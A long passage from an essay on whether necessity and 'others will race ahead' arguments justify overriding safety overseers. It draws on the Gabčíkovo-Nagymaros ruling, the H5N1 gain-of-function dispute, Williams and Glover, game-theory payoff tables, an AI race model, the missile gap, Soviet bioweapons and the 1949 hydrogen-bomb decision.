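The judges found that Hungary had not established a grave and imminent peril. During 1989 Hungary had repeatedly said that it was uncertain about the project's effects and wanted new studies, and the judges held that uncertainty alone could not prove a peril. That June, a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody could yet evaluate the environmental effects, and that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The judges accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive, but they did not think this one was certain. Dredging for building materials had already deepened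 the riverbed near Budapest before 1980.

Hungary also had other ways to respond. It could have tipped gravel into the river below the dam to counter erosion, or treated river water to supply Budapest. These measures would have cost more, but the judges said the extra cost was not decisive. Further upstream, one of the project's dams stood on Hungarian territory, so Hungary could have controlled at least part of the flow into the old riverbed. The two governments were still negotiating changes to the project and its timetable.

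The judges added that even a genuine necessity would not have excused Hungary, because Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty after many technical studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mostly for economic reasons. In February 1989 it agreed to speed the work up, then suspended it three months later.

This last ground seems harsh. Hungary's political system was changing profoundly in 1989, as the judges acknowledged, and a government that comes to see a danger after signing a contract is in a different position from one that caused it. A rule that penalises people for changing their minds also gives them a reason to ignore bad news. The other two grounds are stronger, and either would have defeated the plea.

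Hungary pleaded necessity to justify stopping, and Czechoslovakia used a similar argument to justify continuing. It said Hungary's withdrawal had made it inevitable that Czechoslovakia would divert the Danube on its own territory, which it did in October 1992. In 1991 its president had called the project a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument", but said the problem was that the Gabčíkovo power plant had already been built. According to the court's press release, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), Czechoslovakia had been entitled to prepare the diversion but not to put it into operation. The judges found both states in breach of their obligations, ordered them to negotiate in good faith, and told each to compensate the other.

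The side that wants to depart from the rule already in force has to plead necessity. Hungary had to because the treaty obliged it to build and it wanted to stop. In the cracked-reactor case, the ministry has to if it wants to keep the reactor running, because the normal procedure gives weight to the safety board's call for a shutdown. The board should not have to meet the standard that Hungary failed to meet. A 1 in 100 chance of a major release is far from certain, and a board that had to prove a disaster was coming could almost never close a reactor. The ministry should have to show that the blackouts are more than a fear and that it has tried to buy electricity elsewhere.

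### The defence of more transmissible viruses

In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as an imperfect model for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The usual name for such research is "gain-of-function", although that term also covers a lot of harmless biology.

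Defenders of gain-of-function research say that it helps the world prepare for pandemics. If scientists know which genetic changes allow a bird virus to spread among mammals, health officials can look for those changes in nature and manufacturers can start on vaccines early. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, report that proponents call the experiments necessary and believe they can be done safely. Imperiale and Casadevall think COVID-19 validated some arguments on both sides. The pandemic supports premise 1 because it showed how vulnerable people are to a new virus, but that vulnerability is equally a reason to fear a laboratory escape.

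The overseer in this case was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which can only advise the US government. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* gives its membership as 25 voting experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and non-voting officials from 15 federal agencies and departments. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*, and the journals' editors asked the board to review them.

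In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the following month, the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues defended their research but agreed to pause it for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year.

In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of particular mutations might improve surveillance.

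Publishing the papers did not override the board, because it had withdrawn its safety objection, though a third of those voting on Fouchier's paper disagreed. The votes also have little bearing on premise 3, because the laboratories had already run the risk of an accident by the time the board saw the papers. The members were deciding how much of the research should be published.

Because the government controlled funding, it could intervene earlier. In October 2014 the Department of Health and Human Services paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on potential pandemic pathogens, such as the SARS and MERS viruses, and asked the board for advice. The board recommended lifting the pause once the department had a system for managing the risks. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the department followed this advice and lifted the pause in December 2017. Its new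 rules covered research that makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent, but not research on viruses as they occur in nature.

In May 2025 President Trump went further, signing an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until a new policy was in place, and gave officials 120 days to write one. Unlike the 2017 rules, a blanket suspension does not require anyone to determine whether a particular experiment has a safer substitute.

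### An alternative to what?

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) argues that safer research could do more for public health than such experiments. It starts from the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 statement of ethics for experiments on human beings, which requires an experiment to yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". The US Department of Health and Human Services applied a narrower version of this condition at the time, allowing funding for certain bird flu experiments only if no feasible, less risky method could answer "the same scientific question".

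This difference in wording matters because it determines what counts as an alternative. If the question is whether a particular altered virus will spread between mammals, there may be no substitute for making the virus and testing it. If the aim is to reduce deaths from pandemic flu, there are many substitutes, including better vaccines. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objects to the 2017 rules on similar grounds, arguing that they overlook how different experiments can serve the same values. The energy ministry could similarly make the reactor seem necessary by asking for another way to keep it running rather than another way to keep people warm.

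Lipsitch and Galvani doubt that the experiments would deliver either of the promised benefits. On surveillance, they note that countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu between 2008 and 2013, but one of the two main databases received only about 1,400 genetic sequences of bird H5N1 in that period. Most of those sequences were over eight months old when they became public. Officials relying on such data would probably notice a dangerous strain too late. Even clear warnings do not always lead to action. H7N9, another bird flu, had infected people in China and could spread between ferrets through the air, yet most of the country's live bird markets stayed open.

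The benefit is even more doubtful because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. A change that makes one strain dangerous may do nothing in another, so a list of worrying mutations from the laboratory is an unreliable guide to the danger of viruses circulating in birds. Lipsitch and Galvani make a similar point about vaccines: researchers can try only a few of the ways a virus might adapt to people, and in nature it may adapt in a different way.

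Lipsitch and Galvani propose alternatives including computer models, studies of single viral proteins, comparisons of existing genetic data, and research on seasonal flu strains to which people already have some immunity. Many of these are cheaper than creating new pandemic viruses, so researchers could examine more variants for the same money. Others, such as vaccines that work against many flu strains and faster ways of making vaccines, would help even if no one knew how flu becomes transmissible. In a later CIDRAP commentary, *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), they argued that such approaches "obviate the practical value" of understanding transmission.

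A defender could reasonably say that safer studies would replace much of the research but not all of it. Broadly protective vaccines were still in trials in 2014, so their benefits were also unproven. Governments can fix poor surveillance, and doing so would make knowledge of dangerous mutations more useful. Lipsitch and Galvani concede that a full understanding of how flu spreads between people will eventually require work with whole viruses.

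The appeal to the Nuremberg Code also needs defending, since the Code covers research on human subjects and these experiments use ferrets. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute, Lipsitch and his co-authors acknowledge this but believe the Code's underlying principles apply to risky research more generally. If they do, Lipsitch and his co-authors need to explain how to apply its first principle, that subjects must consent. Nobody can obtain consent from everyone a pandemic might affect, so applying the principle strictly would ban the research whatever its benefits.

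Their case does not depend on the Code, because they also insist that funders compare the experiments with the best safer use of the same money and count only the extra benefit. This requirement is hard to dispute, and it makes premise 3 testable with evidence. A defender would have to name a public health benefit that only the dangerous experiment could provide, and show that it was worth the added risk.

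### How likely an escape is

A second argument was about the size of that added risk. If the experiments are almost perfectly safe, a safer method has little advantage over them.

Lipsitch and Galvani start from an estimate that high-containment laboratories in the United States have two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory operation. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. They cite models in which an accidental flu infection has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 1% to 11% chance of an outbreak over the decade. They note that the H1N1 flu strain that reappeared in 1977 probably came from a laboratory accident.

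Later in 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used similar figures to estimate that each year of this work in one laboratory carried a risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of causing a pandemic. After allowing for how deadly the virus might be, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. These figures are probability-weighted averages, and the most likely result in any year is no deaths.

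In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier replied that the assumptions behind these estimates needed closer examination. He thought averages from other laboratories did not apply to his because it had many safety measures beyond the standard ones. He calculated that each worker had a 1 in 10 million chance of infection per year. With ten workers, the laboratory's annual risk was 1 in a million.

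The biochemist Lynn Klotz disputed this calculation in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015). He compared Fouchier's figure with the rate of two per 1,000 laboratory-years, which is 2,000 times higher. In his example, there is a 3 in 10,000 chance that an infected worker carries the virus into the community and a 10% chance that a pandemic follows. If such a pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be about 4,200 deaths. Substituting Fouchier's 1 in a million for the chance of infection reduces this to 14. Fouchier would probably consider even that too high, because he also thought his critics had overestimated the chance of an infection spreading.

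Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, preferred to count the hours people spend in the laboratory. Laboratories at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work, or about a 1% risk for every 2,000 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work. At that rate, even someone who spent only 200 hours a year in the laboratory would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Fouchier's figure. Three infections are a small sample, and Fouchier may well be right that his laboratory is safer than most, but his figure would hold only if it were thousands of times safer.

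In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time”* (2015), Fouchier maintained that arguments like these did not justify shutting down or restricting a particular line of virus research. He has a point if he is objecting that his critics used general statistics to condemn one laboratory. But funders have to decide about a whole field, including laboratories less careful than his, and general statistics are relevant to that decision.

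A clean safety record cannot settle the disagreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that US laboratories reported no accidental viral infections with the most closely regulated pathogens between 2004 and 2010, but that infections did occur in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan. They add that laboratories everywhere tend to under-report infections. They also cite a statistical rule that if a laboratory has had no infections, the true annual rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of years observed. After a hundred years without an infection, the rate could still be 3% a year. Confirming Fouchier's figure by experience alone would take about three million years without an infection.

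## If we stop, others will not

In *Against Utilitarianism*, abridged from his 1973 essay, the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. George is in poor health, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on it either, but that the laboratory will carry on without George, and the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder. Williams asks what George should do.

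The rival premise is that if we stop, others will continue and the result will be worse. People who use it tend to conflate three claims: that stopping would change nothing, that stopping would make things worse, and that nobody can blame them for something that would have happened anyway. The first two contradict each other, so a minister who wants to override a safety board has to decide which one she is predicting.

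### "It would change nothing"

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this claim in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He noted that it would excuse working as a hired killer, or as a torturer for the South African police of the time, because somebody will always take the job.

Sometimes the claim rests on a mistake about small contributions. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each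 act causes a hundredth of it. By this reasoning, an engineer who contributes a hundredth of a weapon cannot count her share of the harm as zero.

This doesn't answer George's colleague, who argues that George is replaceable. A bandit who takes a whole plate could say the same if another bandit were waiting behind him. Here Glover considers the side effects of refusing. George may find more useful research to do. His refusal might slightly lower the standing of weapons work among chemists who respect him, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

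Williams finds effects of this kind implausible in George's case, because George is not in a public position and other people have probably made up their minds already. Glover accepts that side effects will not always be enough to justify refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job. But he adds that if someone as famous as Bertrand Russell broke with the majority, it could matter enormously.

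A national government, or one of a few leading laboratories, is much closer to Russell's position than to George's. When it withdraws, it takes away money, staff and published results that its followers rely on, and everyone in the field notices, so it is hard to believe that its departure would change nothing. Even if that were true, it would be no better a reason to continue than the claim that a technology is inevitable, whereas George at least has a salary to gain.

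### "It would make things worse"

If George takes the job, he can do less damage than the keener chemist would. Williams argues that utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone, must tell George to accept and think the answer obvious.

Glover raises a practical difficulty for a scientist who joins such a laboratory planning to work as slowly as he can without being sacked. He would have to deceive his colleagues constantly, and people find it hard to confine deceit to one part of their lives. He might also come to despise himself, and he needs some self-respect to behave well at all. Williams points out that utilitarians should give such feelings little weight, because if taking the job really is best, George's guilt about it is irrational by their standards. A defender of the older chemist could add that delaying a chemical weapon is worth a few years of discomfort.

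But there is only one post in George's case, so if he takes it, the keener chemist doesn't get it. Most programmes don't displace their rivals this way, and a country that builds a weapon does not stop its rival from building one. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a reckless one has a 20% chance. If the careful laboratory replaces the reckless one, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If both carry on, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 28%.

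A careful laboratory that wants to continue because a rival is reckless must show that its own work will make the rival stop or slow down, or will protect people from what the rival produces. Evidence that the rival is reckless supports neither prediction. Either may still be true, since a leader can sometimes set safety standards that others follow, and a weapon can deter an attack.

### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

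If two hired killers are both willing to take a contract, each can excuse himself by pointing to the other, and nobody is to blame for the murder. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do, and that a person who gives this up loses something essential to integrity. Glover calls a similar view the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a lie may come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him.

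Glover replies that people who follow this principle keep their own hands clean while others suffer. He uses another of Williams's cases, in which a visitor called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives in a South American town. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one. Glover admires the character of someone who can't bring himself to do it, but thinks refusing is wrong. He compares excessive concern for one's own virtue to the behaviour of an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose only good deed was giving an onion to a beggar. An angel is using an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire when other sinners grab hold too. She kicks them away because it is her onion, and it breaks.

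His reply is strong against a minister who cares more about her conscience than about the citizens who would suffer if a rival won, but it does not make "others would have done it" an adequate excuse. If Jim ought to shoot, it is because nineteen people will live. That the captain would have killed the twentieth man anyway would not be enough reason. Someone who offers this excuse must still show that doing it themselves had a better result. Even then, if Walzer is right about dirty hands, they owe something to the people they harmed.

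### When racing is the best reply

Whether stopping makes things worse depends on what the rival will do and how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to race ahead with a dangerous programme or pause it. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for us, and the same numbers apply to the rival from its side.

| Our choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
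|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

We do best if both sides pause, which is worth 4 to us. Racing against a rival that has paused is worth 3, because we win but have to live with a dangerous technology. Racing against a rival that also races is worth 2, and pausing alone is worth 0. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to us and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pausing is better if *p* is above 2/3. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts.

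Now suppose that winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3.

| Our choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 2 |

Each country now does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paused.

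The rival premise is always true in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt it is true only if the rival is sufficiently likely to race. Inspections may be enough in a stag hunt, because each side wants to pause once it is confident that the other will. That confidence doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where a side does better by racing even when it knows its rival will pause. The two countries would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing. Any penalty above 2 would make pausing best in every case. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will not try inspections that could have worked.

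A government should also sometimes stop even if its rival certainly won't. If racing against a racer were worth −1, because two hurried programmes would probably end in catastrophe, and pausing alone were worth 0, pausing would be better. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, compares this to several cities each dragging a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can do the same, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't show that it would be wise to join them.

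In a stag hunt, asserting the rival premise can also make it true. Suppose each government thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will pause. Pausing has an expected payoff of 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both should pause. Then a minister in one country defends her programme against its safety board by announcing that the other country will never stop. Foreign analysts conclude that she intends to race, and lower their estimate of the chance that her country will pause to 60%. Pausing is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so their government starts to race, and the minister cites this as proof that she was right.

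Glover describes this kind of feedback as a spiral. In a run on a currency, each person who stops buying it makes others trust it less, so even fewer people buy it. The minister partly created the emergency herself, though her belief may have been sincere. She could have reduced the damage by offering to pause if the other country did, and in a stag hunt she would have lost very little by making that offer. In a prisoner's dilemma, her speech would have made no difference because both sides would have raced anyway.

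### Cutting corners to stay ahead

Overseers often have to decide only how many precautions a programme can take without falling too far behind its competitors, because the programme will continue either way. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they think the model also applies to other races that give the winner a large advantage.

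Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

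Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so in equilibrium *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

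The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that the largest possible lead in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution. The figures are calculated from the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive for three levels of knowledge.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
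| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes disaster less likely, because a team that minds a rival's success less has less reason to take risks to prevent it. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but makes it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and differences in capability are large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

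More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, and it takes great risks if that lead is small. Sharing this information can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capabilities, as the rows for an enmity of 0.5 show.

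In equilibrium, each team can truthfully tell its safety staff that more caution would leave it worse off. Yet every team would do better if they were all careful. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if both take full precautions, but only 0.25 in equilibrium. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with many levels of caution instead of two choices.

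The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams cannot drop out or negotiate, and precautions always slow them down. A real programme can lose years to an accident that better precautions would have prevented. The model also assumes that the other teams are racing.

### The missile gap

In late 1957, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, American officials feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. These missiles might have destroyed American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* that he and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

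Greg Thielmann's article for the Arms Control Association, *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, gives the forecast and actual size of the Soviet long-range missile force for 1960. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what the agencies had predicted a year earlier for mid-1961. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), a declassified intelligence estimate, contains the final revision. In *Of myths and missiles*, the space historian Dwayne Day gives the true figure as four. Some of these figures count missiles and others count launchers.

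| When analysts made the estimate | Period it covers | Estimated Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | CIA 100, Air Force 500 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | End of 1960 | CIA 36 | 2 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force about 50) | 4 |

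Ellsberg remembered the new estimate as exactly four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones, but the declassified text gives 10 to 25 launchers. Either figure would have put the Soviet Union behind. According to Thielmann, the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed missile gap.

Part of the error came from confusing what a rival could do with what it would do. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviets could theoretically build. High estimates also suited the Air Force, which made the highest forecasts and stood to gain from a larger missile programme, and John F. Kennedy, who used the missile gap in his campaign for president. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what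 mattered was that the Americans believed in Soviet power. An overseer who is told that a rival will go ahead should therefore ask who supplied the estimate and whether the rival might want people to believe it.

The knowledge gained in this episode differs from the kind that makes a race more dangerous in the model, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. Teams in the model learn how capable their competitors are in a race that is certainly happening, whereas the Americans learned in 1961 that they had a large lead and that their rival was not yet building in quantity. The model's leader also takes more precautions when its lead is large.

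The low number of Soviet missiles did not reflect restraint, however. The September estimate attributes it to a decision, in about 1958, to build only a few of the cumbersome first missiles while developing a better model, but still concludes that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,527, according to an American intelligence estimate published by The Black Vault. Wohlstetter (1974), an American nuclear strategist, complained of a "myth of invariable U.S. overestimation". He argued that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so in which it expected a gap.

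The arms race that Americans had wrongly believed in was real a decade later, and their own build-up may have contributed to it. The CIA concedes in *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of its estimates, that its 1960s forecasts failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. This fits the idea that each side's build-up drove the other's but doesn't prove it, since the Soviets may have wanted a large force all along.

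### A rival that did not stop

The best evidence that rivals will continue if one country stops comes from biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give them up. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. The Soviet Union secretly continued and expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a physician, helped to direct it. A review of his memoir, *Biohazard*, in The New York Review of Books calls the Soviet programme the largest and most advanced in the world.

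An adviser who told Nixon in 1969 that the Soviets would not stop developing biological weapons would have been right. But the argument for continuing also requires that stopping made the result worse, and the case for that is much weaker. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from a Soviet one, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons as a deterrent. A second large programme would also have added its own risks of accident and theft. A defender of the American programme could reply that a threat to retaliate in kind might have deterred some attacks that a nuclear threat would not, or that defensive research suffers when a country gives up offensive work. These are reasonable arguments, but they would have needed evidence beyond the fact that the Soviets would continue.

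The Soviets also made assumptions about their rival. They believed that American scientists were ahead and that the United States would cheat on the treaty. The reviewer leaves open whether those who ran the programme really feared the West or only pretended to. If they did fear it, they were wrong about the American weapons programme, which Nixon had closed, but they had no easy way to check because the treaty set up no inspections. Aerial photographs can reveal a missile site, but an anthrax weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant from above.

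## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

Twenty years before Nixon gave up biological weapons, President Truman had to decide whether the United States should try to build the hydrogen bomb. The government's scientific advisers recommended against it, but three months later Truman went ahead. Both sides put their arguments in writing, and some of the Soviet records are now available, so historians can test all five premises of the necessity argument against the evidence.

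### The answer to the Soviet bomb

In September 1949 an American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The test came four years after Hiroshima, and American physicists had predicted one within about five, but the news still shocked Washington. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes an under secretary of state telling the Cabinet that "we are in a straight race with the Russians".

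Since 1942 a few of these physicists had been thinking about a far more powerful weapon, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and a designer could make the explosion bigger just by adding more. But nobody knew how to ignite it, and hardly anyone worked on the problem between 1947 and 1949.

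Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. On 5 October he proposed an effort to build the Super, on the scale of the Manhattan Project if necessary. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez also campaigned for it. Lawrence and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. Their reasons were that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an expert on light elements, and that a country struggling to match the American stock of atomic bombs had every incentive to try something else. Teller wrote to colleagues that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless".

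This was the starkest form of premises 1 and 2. Both were inferred from what the Soviets could do and might want, much like the missile forecasts of the late 1950s.

### What the committee objected to

The Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a statutory body of nine scientists and engineers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, chaired it. Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

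The General Advisory Committee (1949) did not object to nuclear weapons in general. It recommended producing more fissionable material, adapting atomic bombs for the battlefield, and continuing work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to increase its power. But no member would endorse a high-priority effort to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb.

The committee's main objection was that the weapon's power had no limit. A version carried by aircraft would probably have hundreds of times the explosive effect of existing bombs and devastate hundreds of square miles. One delivered by ship could be larger still. Nobody could use such a weapon only against military targets, and the committee wrote that it would take "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. Six members also feared that the radioactivity from a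 few large hydrogen bombs could have global effects.

The committee had technical doubts too. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less material for atomic bombs. Only a full test could show whether a design was sound, and many tests might be necessary. Even so, the members gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of presenting the technical prospects as gloomy to support a moral conclusion. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, replies that the estimate could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew at the time. Herbert York had experience of such work as the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory.

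Oppenheimer's committee mostly feared what would happen if the bomb worked, so better engineering could not answer its objection. The board in the cracked-reactor case, by contrast, fears that the machine will fail.

### Whether to ask the Soviets first

All eight members hoped the world could avoid the Super and thought an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". They disagreed about what the United States should promise.

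Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. They accepted that the Soviets might go ahead, but did not think an American programme would deter them. They argued that if the Soviets ever used a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reprisal. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on war by holding back.

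The physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Under their proposal, Truman would declare the programme wrong on ethical principles and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the Super. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country could not complete the weapon without testing it. The United States would very probably detect a test, since an explosion equivalent to several million tons of TNT is harder to hide than an anthrax plant.

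In terms of the payoff tables, the majority thought the United States could bear to pause alone, while Fermi and Rabi wanted to find out whether the Soviet Union would pause too. Galison and Bernstein complain that neither group addressed the other's reasoning. Fermi and Rabi wrote, like the majority, that atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation, so they needed to explain why a Soviet Super would release the United States from its promise. The committee also did not explain why it had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 but now wanted none. Oppenheimer himself had written on 21 October that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon".

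These are fair criticisms of a report that eight people wrote in a weekend. They are less effective against its claim about retaliation, which supporters of the Super had to refute to establish premise 1.

### The same facts, opposite advice

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), records a three-to-two split among the commissioners. The chairman, David Lilienthal, recommended against developing the bomb at that time, as did Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed or looked hopeless. Their position was closer to the Fermi–Rabi proposal than one would guess from the vote.

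All five commissioners accepted the same technical premises. The Soviets could probably build a Super about as quickly as the Americans, and the United States would probably detect their first test. Supers might not greatly increase the damage American forces could inflict by 1956. The weapon might leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, because ships could carry the largest ones. About ten Supers might also dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and the commissioners were still waiting for a tentative answer on that.

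Strauss tried to get definite answers from Smyth by putting questions to him in writing, and Smyth replied on the same page. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could build a Super and that they might try. Asked whether the United States could then afford not to have one, he wrote that he didn't know, and asked whether it could afford an international situation "for which we are in part responsible". Strauss labelled the page "Oversimplification", but his questions had left out the problem Smyth raised, that the United States had helped create the need for the weapon.

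The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, made the military case in November and January. They wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the Super when the United States did not. They argued that an American Super might deter a war or help to win it, and that finding out whether it worked would cost only $100 million to $200 million. They denied any intention of destroying large cities as an end in itself, and held that the military advantages decisively outweighed the moral objections. The committee's majority had written that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. Neither side measured the dangers or the advantages, so both the defence and the denial of premise 4 rested on judgement alone.

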